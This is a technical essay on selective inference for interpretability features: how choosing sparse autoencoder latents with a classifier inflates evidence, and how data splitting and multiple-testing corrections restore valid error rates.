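# Selective Inference for Interpretability Features Chosen by a Classifier

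## What a classifier selects, and what is then claimed

Selective inference is the branch of statistics that provides tests with valid error rates for hypotheses chosen by looking at the data. An ordinary significance test assumes that the researcher chose the hypothesis beforehand. If the researcher instead searches the data for the most striking pattern and then tests that pattern on the same data, which statisticians call double dipping, the usual error rates no longer hold.

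This problem arises on a large scale in interpretability research, the study of how neural networks work inside. Researchers break a language model's internal state into tens of thousands of components, use labelled texts to find the few that best separate one kind of text from another, and report those few as the model's features for the task. To judge such a report, a reader has to know how the researchers searched and what they are claiming when they call a component a "feature".

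### Activations and dictionaries

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes, for every token, a list of numbers called activations. On the standard view a single number in that list mixes several unrelated concepts, so researchers train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the list as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, write it as

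$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector for one token, with $n$ entries. The first equation, the encoder, turns $x$ into $M$ non-negative numbers, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The second, the decoder, multiplies each nonzero number by a fixed direction and adds up the results. Each of the $M$ units, called a latent, has an activation on every token (its entry in $f(x)$) and a direction in the model's activation space (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty for each nonzero latent.

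The full set of latents is the dictionary, and $M$ is its width. L0, the average number of active latents per token, measures its sparsity. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the download page for one of these families, lists widths from about 16,000 to a million and target L0 values from 10 to 150.

Training uses no labels, so a latent starts without a name. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor collection, uses the word "latent" for the learned directions to distinguish them from the concepts that the model supposedly represents. A feature is then a latent plus a claim that it represents some concept or behaviour.

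Suppose a researcher has a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the smallest width in both collections, and 2,000 film reviews, half labelled positive and half negative, and wants to know which latents are related to sentiment. The question is older than SAEs. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on Amazon product reviews and found that the value of just one of its 4,096 units separated positive from negative film reviews with 92.30% test accuracy.

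### From 16,384 latents to a short list

A latent has one activation per token, but a review has one label, so the first step is to pool the activations into one number per review. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, take the maximum over token positions $t$:

$$a_i(x) = \max_t f_i(x,t).$$

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, mostly use each latent's activation on the last token instead of its maximum over all tokens. Adding tokens to a text can raise that maximum but never lower it, so if angry reviewers write longer reviews, max-pooling will make many latents look like detectors of negative sentiment. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting every text into 64-token pieces.

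Next, each latent gets a score for how well its pooled activation goes with the label. The simplest is the absolute mean difference, with $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative reviews:

$$\Delta_i = \left|\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{x\in +} a_i(x) - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{x\in -} a_i(x)\right|.$$

Before SAEs existed, researchers scored individual neurons by mean difference, as well as by mutual information and the coefficients of penalised classifiers (*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, 2023). The mean difference has the weakness of depending on the latent's scale. Suppose one latent averages 12 on positive reviews and 9 on negative ones, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group, and another averages 0.9 and 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each. The mean difference ranks the first latent well above the second (3 against 0.6), although the first latent's two groups overlap heavily. *Activation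 Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) still selects latents this way, but says a normalised rule would be more robust.

Cohen's $d$ does the normalising. It divides the difference by the spread within the groups:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{+}-\bar a_i^{-}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}}=\sqrt{\frac{(n_+-1)(s_i^{+})^2+(n_--1)(s_i^{-})^2}{n_++n_--2}}.$$

The two latents above now score 0.3 and 1.0, which reverses their order. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

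The third common score, the AUC (area under the ROC curve), ignores the size of activations and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly drawn positive review has a higher pooled activation than a randomly drawn negative one:

$$\text{AUC}_i = \frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{j\in +}\sum_{k\in -}\left(\mathbb{1}[a_{ij}>a_{ik}]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[a_{ij}=a_{ik}]\right).$$

An AUC of 0.5 means no information and 1 means perfect separation; a latent that fires more on negative reviews scores below 0.5. The half credit for ties matters for sparse latents, which are zero on most texts. Ma and colleagues omit it from their printed formula. A latent that fires on a fifth of the positive reviews and on no negative reviews gets an AUC of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. This score is modest, even though the latent is never wrong when it fires, because AUC favours broad latents over rare, precise ones.

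The last step is to rank the latents by score and keep the top $k$. Ma and colleagues kept 100, and their mean $d$ ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 across the main settings. Ranking by AUC or by a ratio of firing frequencies instead selected largely the same latents.

A classifier can also choose latents jointly. Logistic regression gives each latent a coefficient $\beta_i$, sums coefficient times activation, and converts the total into a probability with the S-shaped logistic function $s$. An L1 penalty adds a charge for the absolute size of the coefficients. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, who classify text as human or AI-written from max-pooled latents at four layers, minimise

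$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{BCE}\big(y_j,\ s(\beta^\top a(x_j))\big)+\lambda\sum_i|\beta_i|,$$

where BCE, the binary cross-entropy, measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit the labels $y_j$. The charge stays proportional to a coefficient's size all the way down to zero, so a latent that improves the fit only a little ends up with a coefficient of exactly zero. The latents that keep non-zero coefficients are the selection, and a larger $\lambda$ shortens the list.

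Many pipelines combine the rules. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) standardises every latent, selects 16 to 256 of them by absolute mean difference, then fits an L1-penalised regression and examines coefficient sizes. It warns that these coefficients are biased and change with the number of latents included, so it ranks each latent by its median position over several fits.

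All of these are selection rules, procedures that turn labelled data into a short list. The candidate set is everything they search, and it is usually larger than one dictionary. A researcher who tries three dictionaries of 16,384 latents at each of four layers, then reports the best latent, has searched 12 × 16,384 = 196,608 candidates.

### Tests and error rates

Any score computed from a sample of 2,000 reviews is partly due to chance. To assess the role of chance, a statistician starts with a null hypothesis, which a test is designed to rule out. For a latent in the running example, the null hypothesis is that pooled activation has the same distribution in positive and negative reviews across the population from which the sample was drawn. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that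 the null hypothesis is true.

A p-value below 0.05 is mild evidence about a latent that the researcher picked in advance, but very weak evidence about one found by searching 16,384 latents, since about 819 would pass that threshold even if none had anything to do with sentiment. Researchers who test many latents therefore control an error rate for the whole list. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that the list contains at least one false discovery. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false discoveries among the latents reported. With 100 reported latents, an FDR of 5% allows about five false discoveries on average, whereas an FWER of 5% means that 95 studies in 100 would report none. FDR is probably the sensible target for an exploratory list, but a paper that builds its argument on one latent needs something closer to FWER.

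The other protection is held-out data, meaning labelled examples not used in any choice made before the test, including the choice of layer, dictionary, pooling and $k$. Kantamneni and colleagues choose their methods on validation data and report the result on a separate test set, noting that picking the best of many SAEs by test score could have misled them. The split must also keep together examples that come from the same source. *ESSI* (2026), which searches for SAE latents that match visual concepts, classifies image patches but holds out 20% of the images whole, so that patches from one image never fall on both sides of the split. When reviews are cut into 64-token pieces, all the pieces of a review must likewise stay on the same side.

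### Four claims under one word

Papers call the surviving latents "task-relevant", and they do not all mean the same thing. In *Less is Enough* (2026) the phrase does not involve a label: a language model reads the ten text spans that most strongly activate a latent and rates whether they bear on the task. Where a classifier did the selecting, the phrase can carry any of four claims, in rough order of strength:

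1. Association: the latent goes with the label in the population that the dataset samples.
2. Added information: it helps predict the label even when all the other latents are known.
3. Generality: it tracks the concept, here sentiment, outside the dataset.
4. Use: the model relies on it when it produces its output.

A claim of association needs the least evidence. Either a good score on held-out reviews or a test on the original reviews that accounts for the search is enough to rule out luck. Neither shows why the latent goes with the label, or whether the dictionary learned anything in particular. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs with key parts frozen at random values scored 0.69 on a standard probing benchmark, while fully trained ones scored 0.72.

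Comparing predictions with and without the latent, while keeping the others, tests whether it adds information. The null hypothesis is that the label is conditionally independent of this latent given the others. Radford and colleagues reached 92.88% with all 4,096 units, barely more than with the sentiment unit alone, and concluded that this unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed that unit and found that the classifier hardly suffered, and that 100 random units could outperform the sentiment unit. Both findings can hold if many units carry the same information, because the best one is then nearly sufficient on its own but can be removed with little loss. A non-zero L1 coefficient does not establish that a latent adds information, because the penalty tends to keep one of two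 near-duplicates and drop the other, and noise can determine which.

A claim that a latent tracks a concept in general has to be tested on text where the concept and the dataset's usual patterns don't occur together. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99 on held-out data. When they translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent fired on the English words but not at all on the French ones. In another of their datasets, a latent distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82 while firing mainly on full stops and other punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A property that goes with the label in the dataset but is not the concept claimed is a confound. More data from the same source would only make the latent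 look better. Ma and colleagues, who study reasoning, therefore require that a latent not fire on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and that it still fire when a paraphrase keeps the meaning. Likewise, a sentiment latent should not fire on a neutral mention of a shop called Excellent Shoes.

The claim that a model uses a latent is about the model's computation, and the direct evidence for it comes from intervention. The researcher ablates the latent (removes its contribution) or steers with it (adds its direction), then measures the change in the output. When Radford and colleagues fixed their unit at its positive or negative extreme, the network mostly wrote reviews with the matching sentiment. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports the same kind of evidence for a single direction in several language models.

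Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that, for a broad class of response functions, a feature's correlation with the label cannot establish how intervening on the feature would change the output. Ordinary text shows only how the output responds to the ways activations naturally vary. An intervention usually changes activations in other ways, and two models that agree on all the observed text can respond to it differently. In the paper's smallest example, two coordinates always hold the same value, and the output depends only on the second. A probe, meaning a simple classifier or regression trained on activations, fits the first coordinate perfectly, but steering along it does nothing. The example also shows that the four claims are not nested, because the model uses the second coordinate even though it adds no information beyond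 the first.

*UNMASK* (2026) reports that groups of sentiment words, such as "awful" or "brilliant", passed its statistical checks on two collections of film reviews, with odds ratios of at least 4.3 and 2.7. However, none of eight such patterns qualified as exploited by the classifier under causal verification, and the mean change in predicted probability was 0.67 percentage points. Redundancy may partly explain this, since a review that loses one negative adjective usually has others.

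### Three bodies of text

A selected feature depends on three collections of text, and a phrase like "we validated on new data" is hard to judge without knowing which of them was new.

The dictionary has its own training text, which determines which latents are available to select. Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs of about 16,400 latents on 4 billion tokens resembling the model's pretraining data. This text has no labels, so a review that appears both there and in the labelled set does not reveal its label during SAE training.

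The labelled set is where selection and testing happen, and the demand for held-out data applies to it first of all.

In Dugan and colleagues' pipeline, a language model names a latent by reading 10 documents on which it is active to varying degrees and writing a description of at most 20 words. The model then predicts, from the description alone, how active the latent is on each of 50 documents. The name's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. These documents come from the corpus used to train the classifier, and in two of the three versions of the detector, the same corpus was also used to fine-tune the dictionary. Dugan and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy on separate test collections, but they wrote and scored the names using only the training corpus.

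A latent's description can be wrong even when the statistics about it are right. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

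## How much selection alone inflates the evidence

Suppose none of the 16,384 latents in the running example is related to sentiment. If a researcher ranks them by Cohen's $d$, the top latent will still score well above zero. A reported score is evidence of an association only if it exceeds what this kind of search produces from noise, so the first step is to calculate that baseline.

### The best of 16,384 unrelated latents

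With $n$ reviews in each class, the $d$ of an unrelated latent scatters around zero with a standard error of about $\sqrt{2/n}$. Dividing $d$ by its standard error gives a z-score, which behaves roughly like a draw from the standard normal distribution. If the $M$ latents are independent and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, then

$$P\big(\max_i |z_i| \le t\big) = \big(2\Phi(t)-1\big)^M.$$

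For $M = 16{,}384$ this probability reaches one half at $t \approx 4.1$, so the best unrelated latent typically lies about 4.1 standard errors from zero. With 100 reviews per class, the standard error is 0.141 and the winning $d$ is typically about 0.58, a medium effect. With 1,000 per class, the winning $d$ is about 0.18. The corresponding AUCs are about 0.67 and 0.55. In one search in twenty, the winning $d$ is at least 0.66 with 100 reviews per class, or 0.21 with 1,000.

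The calculation assumes independent latents, normal scores and independent reviews. Latents in a real dictionary are not independent, since many are near-duplicates. For jointly normal scores, correlation can only lower the typical maximum, so 4.1 is too high, but not by much. If the 16,384 latents were equivalent to only 1,638 independent ones, the maximum would still be about 3.5, or a $d$ of 0.50 with 100 reviews per class.

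Dependence between texts has a larger effect in the opposite direction, increasing the noise. If a researcher cuts 100 reviews per class into ten pieces each, and the pieces of a review closely resemble one another, noise can reach about 0.58, rather than the 0.18 expected from 1,000 independent texts per class.

### Latents that rarely fire

The normal approximation is poor for latents that are zero on almost every text. Suppose each unrelated latent fires on exactly 10 of the 2,000 reviews. The chance that all ten are positive is about $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so about 16 of the 16,384 latents fire only on positive reviews, and another 16 only on negative ones. Anyone who opens one of these latents sees ten reviews with the same label and would find it hard to attribute that to chance. If each latent fired on only five reviews, about 512 would fire only on positive reviews.

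Whether such latents reach the short list depends on the score. A latent that fires on ten positive reviews, with equal activations throughout, has a $d$ of 0.14 and an AUC of 0.505, both below the highest noise scores in the previous calculation. A rule that rewards purity, such as the share of a latent's firings that fall on positive texts or the ratio of firing frequencies in the two classes, ranks it at the top.

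Geneticists have found a similar problem. *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability* (2011) compares ways of choosing genes that predict disease. Two of the methods, relative entropy and the Bhattacharyya distance, kept picking genes with low expression and a few outliers. When the outliers happened to fall in one class, the ratio of the two classes' variances became very large, and so did the score. The two methods chose the same genes more consistently than random selection did, but those genes predicted less accurately than random ones.

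### The winner's curse

Selection also distorts the scores of latents that really are related to the label. Let $\theta$ be a latent's true $d$, and let its estimate $X$ be normal around $\theta$ with standard error $\sigma$. The researcher reports the latent only if $X$ exceeds a cutoff $c$. Writing $X = \theta + \sigma Z$, with $Z$ standard normal, turns the condition $X > c$ into $Z > a$, where $a = (c-\theta)/\sigma$. The average of $Z$ above $a$ is

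$$E[Z \mid Z>a] = \frac{\int_a^\infty z\,\varphi(z)\,dz}{1-\Phi(a)} = \frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)},$$

because the normal density $\varphi$ satisfies $\varphi'(z) = -z\varphi(z)$. Therefore

$$E[X \mid X>c] = \theta + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}.$$

The second term is always positive. This is the winner's curse: an estimate selected for being large exceeds the true value on average.

A latent with a true $d$ of 0.3, measured on 100 reviews per class ($\sigma = 0.141$) with a cutoff of 0.5, has $a \approx 1.42$. It passes the cutoff about 8% of the time, and when it does, the reported value averages about 0.56, nearly twice the true value. The usual 95% confidence interval around the reported value contains 0.3 in only about 68% of those cases. The same latent exceeds 0.58, the typical best score from pure noise, only about 2% of the time, so with this few reviews a latent with a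 modest but real effect will usually score below the best noise latent.

Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove the general result for estimates that can pass the cutoff in either direction. The relative exaggeration depends only on the ratio of the true effect to the estimate's standard error, and falls as a study's power (its chance of detecting the effect) rises. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that when a medical trial of median power reaches significance, it overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9.

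A stricter cutoff makes the exaggeration worse. To keep the family-wise error rate at 5% across 16,384 latents, the researcher in the example would need a cutoff of about 0.66, and a latent with a true $d$ of 0.3 that passed it would have an average observed $d$ of about 0.7. So even when a multiple-testing correction correctly identifies a latent as associated with the label, the reported $d$ can be more than double the true value. With more data, such as 1,000 reviews per class, a cutoff of 0.18 is enough to exceed typical noise, the latent passes more than 99% of the time, and the exaggeration is negligible.

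### Counting everything the researcher could have reported

The candidate set so far has been one dictionary at one layer, but public collections offer far more. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides dictionaries of about 65,000 latents for all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, each at two sparsity levels, for a total of 4.7 million latents. *Llama Scope* (2024) covers every layer of Llama-3.1 8B at four sites per layer and two widths, for a total of about 21 million. Researchers have good reasons to search across such a collection. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, reports that classifiers built on a few latents score higher at later layers of the Gemma 2 models, but every layer a researcher tries adds candidates.

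| Candidates | Typical largest absolute z-score | $d$, 100 texts per class | $d$, 1,000 texts per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 latent, picked in advance | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 16,384 (one dictionary) | 4.1 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 196,608 (three dictionaries at each of four layers) | 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| 4.7 million (*Qwen-Scope*, Qwen3-8B) | 5.3 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 21 million (*Llama Scope*) | 5.5 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

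These figures again treat the latents as independent. The maximum grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Most of the inflation therefore comes from searching the first dictionary, and trying three pooling rules as well as every layer barely raises the best single score. A tenfold increase in labelled texts reduces the inflation more than a thousandfold increase in latents raises it.

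The number of latents in the final classifier, $k$, has a much larger effect. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) derives how strongly the best combination of $k$ out of $M$ variables correlates with an outcome unrelated to all of them. If the variables are uncorrelated and the sample of $N$ texts is large, $N$ times the squared correlation is distributed approximately like the sum of the $k$ largest of $M$ squared standard normal draws. For 16,384 latents and 2,000 reviews, the best single latent reaches a correlation of about 0.09 by chance, but the best ten together reach about 0.26, equivalent to a $d$ of roughly 0.5. In a genetics example from the paper, 25 genes chosen from 47,292 measurements on 90 people predicted another gene's activity with a correlation of 0.92. Fan and colleagues point out that this figure means little without knowing the correlation that the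 best 25 unrelated measurements would achieve.

Some candidates never appear in a log because the researcher never ran them. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a single test can carry a multiple-comparisons problem if the researcher would have run a different test on different data. A p-value describes how often a procedure would produce such a result across repeated samples, so it must account for what the researcher would have done in those samples. In one study they discuss, on men's arm circumference and views on redistribution, the key result was not significant in the American data with the questionnaire scale from the Danish part of the study. It became significant after the researchers removed two items that fitted poorly with the rest. Gelman and Loken grant that such a decision may make perfect sense, but it depended on the data.

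Selection can also inflate the evidence in an SAE study when nobody is fishing for a result. A researcher looks at the top latents at layer 12, sees that they fire on punctuation, moves to layer 20, finds a latent that fires on enthusiastic praise, and tests that one latent once. If a latent at layer 12 had looked plausible, the researcher would have tested it instead. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* (2022) describes how researchers alternate between preliminary plots and preliminary statistics over months until they lose track of which came first. By then nobody can reconstruct the set of candidates, and only a test on held-out data can show whether the result holds.

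### Cross-validation after selection

Many researchers would answer that they cross-validated. In ten-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into ten folds, trains a classifier on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set. The average accuracy is a fair estimate for new data only if every step that uses the labels is repeated in each round, using only that round's nine training folds.

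Suppose instead that the researcher picks the top latents using all 200 reviews and then makes the folds. The choice of latents now depends on the reviews in every test fold. If the top latent is pure noise with a $d$ of 0.58 in the whole dataset, its $d$ will average about 0.58 in the test folds too, because they are random tenths of the same data. A classifier that uses only this latent will label about 61% of the test reviews correctly, and one that uses the ten best noise latents will label nearly 80% correctly. On new reviews, both would be right half the time.

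Genomics researchers learned this around 2002, when studies typically had fewer than 100 tissue samples and thousands of genes. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) re-examined two well-known datasets, one with 62 colon samples and 2,000 genes, the other with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes. Earlier work had reported near-perfect classification from two or three genes. Ambroise and McLachlan selected genes for a simple linear classifier and measured its error by cross-validation. When they selected the genes outside the cross-validation loop, three genes gave an error of 6.5% on the colon data and zero on the leukaemia data. When they repeated the selection inside every fold, the errors were about 15% and 5%. The genes did carry information, but less than the published accuracy suggested.

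They then shuffled the colon labels at random, so that no gene could predict them, and repeated the whole procedure on 20 shuffled datasets with a support vector machine, another linear classifier. When they selected genes outside the cross-validation loop, the average cross-validated error was close to zero for 128 genes and about 10% for eight. When they selected genes inside the loop, it was between 40% and 45%, about the error expected from guessing with 40 tumour and 22 normal samples.

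*Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data* (Simon, Radmacher and colleagues, 2003) made the same point with a simulation. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (Simon, 2003) describes the simulation's design and results. Each simulated dataset had 20 profiles of 6,000 genes, all drawn from one distribution, and the researchers arbitrarily labeled ten profiles class 1 and the other ten class 2. An unbiased method should misclassify about 10 of the 20.

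| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Test on the training data | No errors in 98.2% of datasets |
| Select genes on all the data, then cross-validate | No errors in 90.2% of datasets |
| Repeat the selection inside cross-validation | Median of 11 errors in 20, range 0 to 20 |

Cross-validating after selection corrected almost none of the bias. With 20 samples, even the correct procedure can by luck return a perfect score on noise, as the range in the last row shows. Simon also describes a real study that predicted the spread of breast cancer. Among the 44 patients who stayed free of disease, the improper procedure misclassified 27% and the proper one 41%. The researchers had calculated both figures but reported the 41% only in supplementary material on a website.

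Four years after Ambroise and McLachlan's paper warned of the error, *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* (2006) still found it in a fairly large number of publications. Choosing the best of several classifiers by cross-validated error adds another bias, even if each classifier was cross-validated properly. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* (2009) tried ten methods with various settings on gene data and called the effect of picking the best one drastic.

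### Double dipping in brain imaging

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, looked for this kind of mistake in all 134 functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) papers that five leading journals published in 2008. In 57 of them (42%), at least one analysis used the same data for selection and testing in a way that made the two statistically dependent. Another 20 papers (14%) gave too little detail to tell. A paper's main claim may not rest on the faulty analysis, and many of the distortions may be small, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong.

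They also showed how large the distortion can get. In one experiment, people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select voxels (the small volumes that make up a brain scan) that differed between conditions, then trained a classifier on half the runs and tested it on the other half. It identified both the object category and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers. When they selected voxels from the training half alone, accuracy for the object category fell to about 75%, which was still significant, and accuracy for the task fell to chance.

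Strict correction at the selection stage does not make it safe to reuse the data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with the family-wise error rate held at 5%, and then compared A with B on the same data. The region was real, yet 20 of 100 simulations showed a difference between A and B at the 5% level, because voxels whose noise favoured A were more likely to be selected. The same bias arises when a researcher selects latents by comparing positive with negative reviews, then uses the same positive reviews to show that those latents respond more to praise than to neutral text.

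In SAE research, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) warns that most of the latents that seem to correlate with sentiment may be false positives, and selects 129 of 512 latents with a method designed to control the false discovery rate. Its further support for the selection is circular, because it compares the selected and rejected latents on the same statistic that determined the selection. The paper reports a Cohen's $d$ of 1.79 between the two groups, but splitting purely random normal numbers into the top quarter and the rest gives a $d$ of about 2.5. The paper also cites a ratio of 5.4 between the groups' average scores. Normal noise would give a ratio of only about 2, but heavier-tailed noise would give more.

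Enkhbayar also takes a training accuracy of 77.4% as proof of meaningful signal because it far exceeds 50%, but 50% is the wrong baseline. The classifier had 1,024 inputs (the 512 latents and a synthetic counterpart of each) and 4,096 training sentences. An ordinary least-squares classifier with 1,024 inputs of pure noise would get about 72% of those sentences right. The L1 penalty in the paper's classifier would lower that figure somewhat. Guo and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their latents on 7,063 prompts and taking every estimate from 1,755 others.

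## Selecting on one part of the data and testing on another

Guo and colleagues choose latents on some of the labelled texts and test them on the others, an approach statisticians call data splitting. Terada and Shimodaira (2019), in *Selective inference after feature selection via multiscale bootstrap*, trace the idea to the statistician David Cox in 1975 and note the drawback that both steps have less data.

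### The procedure

Suppose the researcher has 800 film reviews, 400 positive and 400 negative.

1. Group the reviews into units that are independent of one another, such as documents, authors or templates, and randomly assign whole units to two halves.
2. Make every choice on the first half: layer, dictionary, pooling rule, score and length of the list. Any validation data must also come from this half.
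3. Freeze the list, along with the direction of each latent's association and the test to run.
4. Run that test once on the second half.
5. Correct for the number of latents on the list. With 20 latents and an FWER of 5%, each needs a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025.
6. Report all 20 results, including the failures.

The halves are independent, so the noise that helped a latent get onto the list doesn't affect its score in the second half. The researcher can therefore analyze that score as if they had picked the latent in advance. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) shows that this holds for any selection rule, even unplanned, unrecorded exploration. The multiple-testing correction only needs to cover 20 tests, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for each latent on the list.

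Step 6 matters because the winner's curse returns if the researcher reports only the latents that pass. With 200 reviews per class in the second half, a latent with a true $d$ of 0.3 passes about half the time, and when it passes, its estimate averages 0.38.

Step 3 is easy to break without noticing. If a researcher finds that max-pooled scores fail on the second half and switches to last-token activations, the researcher is now selecting on the second half too.

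### Texts that share a source

Splitting fails if the same noise appears in both halves. Suppose a dataset has 400 texts per class, made by filling 40 templates with ten film titles each. Some latents respond to the template's wording but not the title. Such a latent has only 40 independent values per class, so the best of 16,384 latents unrelated to the class will have a $d$ of about 0.9. If the researcher splits the texts at random, almost every template will appear in both halves, and the latent will score about 0.9 again in the second half. The standard error in a standard test would be 0.1 there, so the latent would score nine standard errors from zero even though the effect is pure noise.

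Assigning whole templates to one half or the other prevents the leak, but the test must also treat the template as the unit of analysis. The second half has 20 templates per class, and the true standard error is about 0.32. If the researcher still assumes 0.1, about a third of the unrelated latents will pass the 0.0025 threshold. Averaging each latent's activations within a template before testing avoids this.

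Copied text causes similar trouble. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use SAE latents to find what predicts clicks on headlines, the ratings of restaurant reviews and the party of congressional speakers. Their headlines come from randomised experiments on Upworthy, which sometimes used the same headline in several experiments. Splitting by experiment alone would have put copies on both sides, so they also made sure that no identical headline appeared in both the training and the held-out data. This check misses headlines that differ by a word. To catch those, a researcher can group texts that share long runs of words and keep each group on one side of the split.

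Movva and colleagues cut the speeches into ten-sentence chunks, kept all the chunks of a speech on the same side of the split, and tested on only one chunk per speech. A politician who gave many speeches can still appear on both sides, always with the same party label, so a latent that picks up one senator's favorite phrases could predict party on both. Splitting by speaker rather than by speech would prevent this.

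### What splitting costs

With 200 reviews per class in each half, the standard error of $d$ is 0.1. A related latent first has to reach the top 20 on the first half. If the other latents are unrelated to sentiment and independent of one another, that takes a z-score of about 3.23. It then has to reach 3.02 on the second half, the two-sided threshold for a p-value of 0.0025. Because the halves are independent, the two probabilities multiply:

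$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{0.1}-3.23\right)\times\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{0.1}-3.02\right).$$

An alternative is to test all 16,384 latents on all 800 reviews with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. The standard error falls to 0.071, but the threshold rises to 4.67 standard errors.

| True $d$ | Reaches the top 20 | Passes the test if selected | Power with splitting | Power with Bonferroni on all the data |
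|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | 98% | 94% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 78% | 84% | 65% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 49% | 20% | 34% |

Splitting has lower power in every row, and the relative loss is greatest for weak latents. To reach 34% power at a $d$ of 0.3, splitting would need about 490 reviews per class instead of 400.

The final correction covers only 20 tests, but the size of the candidate set still matters because noise latents can take places on the list. With the 21 million latents of *Llama Scope*, power at a $d$ of 0.5 would be 53% with splitting and 86% with Bonferroni. The latent of interest will also rarely make the list of 20 if 50 related latents are more strongly associated with sentiment.

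At a $d$ of 0.3, the number of latents kept has little effect on power, which is 18% with 5 latents, 20% with 20 and 19% with 100. With 20 latents, testing only in the direction frozen in step 3 raises power from 20% to 23%. An even split is close to the best ratio, since using three quarters of the reviews for selection lowers power to 12% and using one quarter lowers it to 10%. The ratio hardly matters when there is plenty of data. Movva and colleagues held out about 30% of their 14,200 headline pairs to improve power, but less than 5% of their 220,000 restaurant reviews, which still gave them 10,000 held-out reviews.

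### When splitting is still the better choice

Bonferroni requires a complete list of candidates and a p-value for each. A researcher who reads the top latents, discards those that fire on punctuation and asks a language model to name the rest has no such list. Methods that test on the same data and adjust for the selection require a formal description of the selection rule and usually a new derivation for each rule, according to Neufeld and colleagues. Splitting requires neither a complete candidate list nor a formal selection rule, so it is the natural choice whenever human or model judgement is part of the selection.

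Another reason to split the data is that some tests take too much compute to run on every latent. Computing a mean difference for 16,384 latents takes seconds, but ablating each one, or having a model judge its name against thousands of texts, takes far longer. A researcher who can run such a test on only 20 latents has to select them first.

Splitting also gives more reliable intervals when the search picks the wrong candidate. Neufeld and colleagues simulated many candidates, only one of which had a real effect, and computed Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals for whichever candidate scored highest. The intervals contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the highest scorer was noise. An interval from the second half of a split would contain the true value 90% of the time in both cases.

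For a simple score on a known dictionary, with no judgement involved, the table favours using all the data.

### Combining many splits

With a single split, whether a latent with a $d$ of 0.3 passes depends partly on which reviews land in which half, so two researchers with the same data can get different answers. *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* (Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann, 2009) calls this a "p-value lottery". A researcher could also keep reshuffling the reviews until a favourite latent passes, which would be another form of selection.

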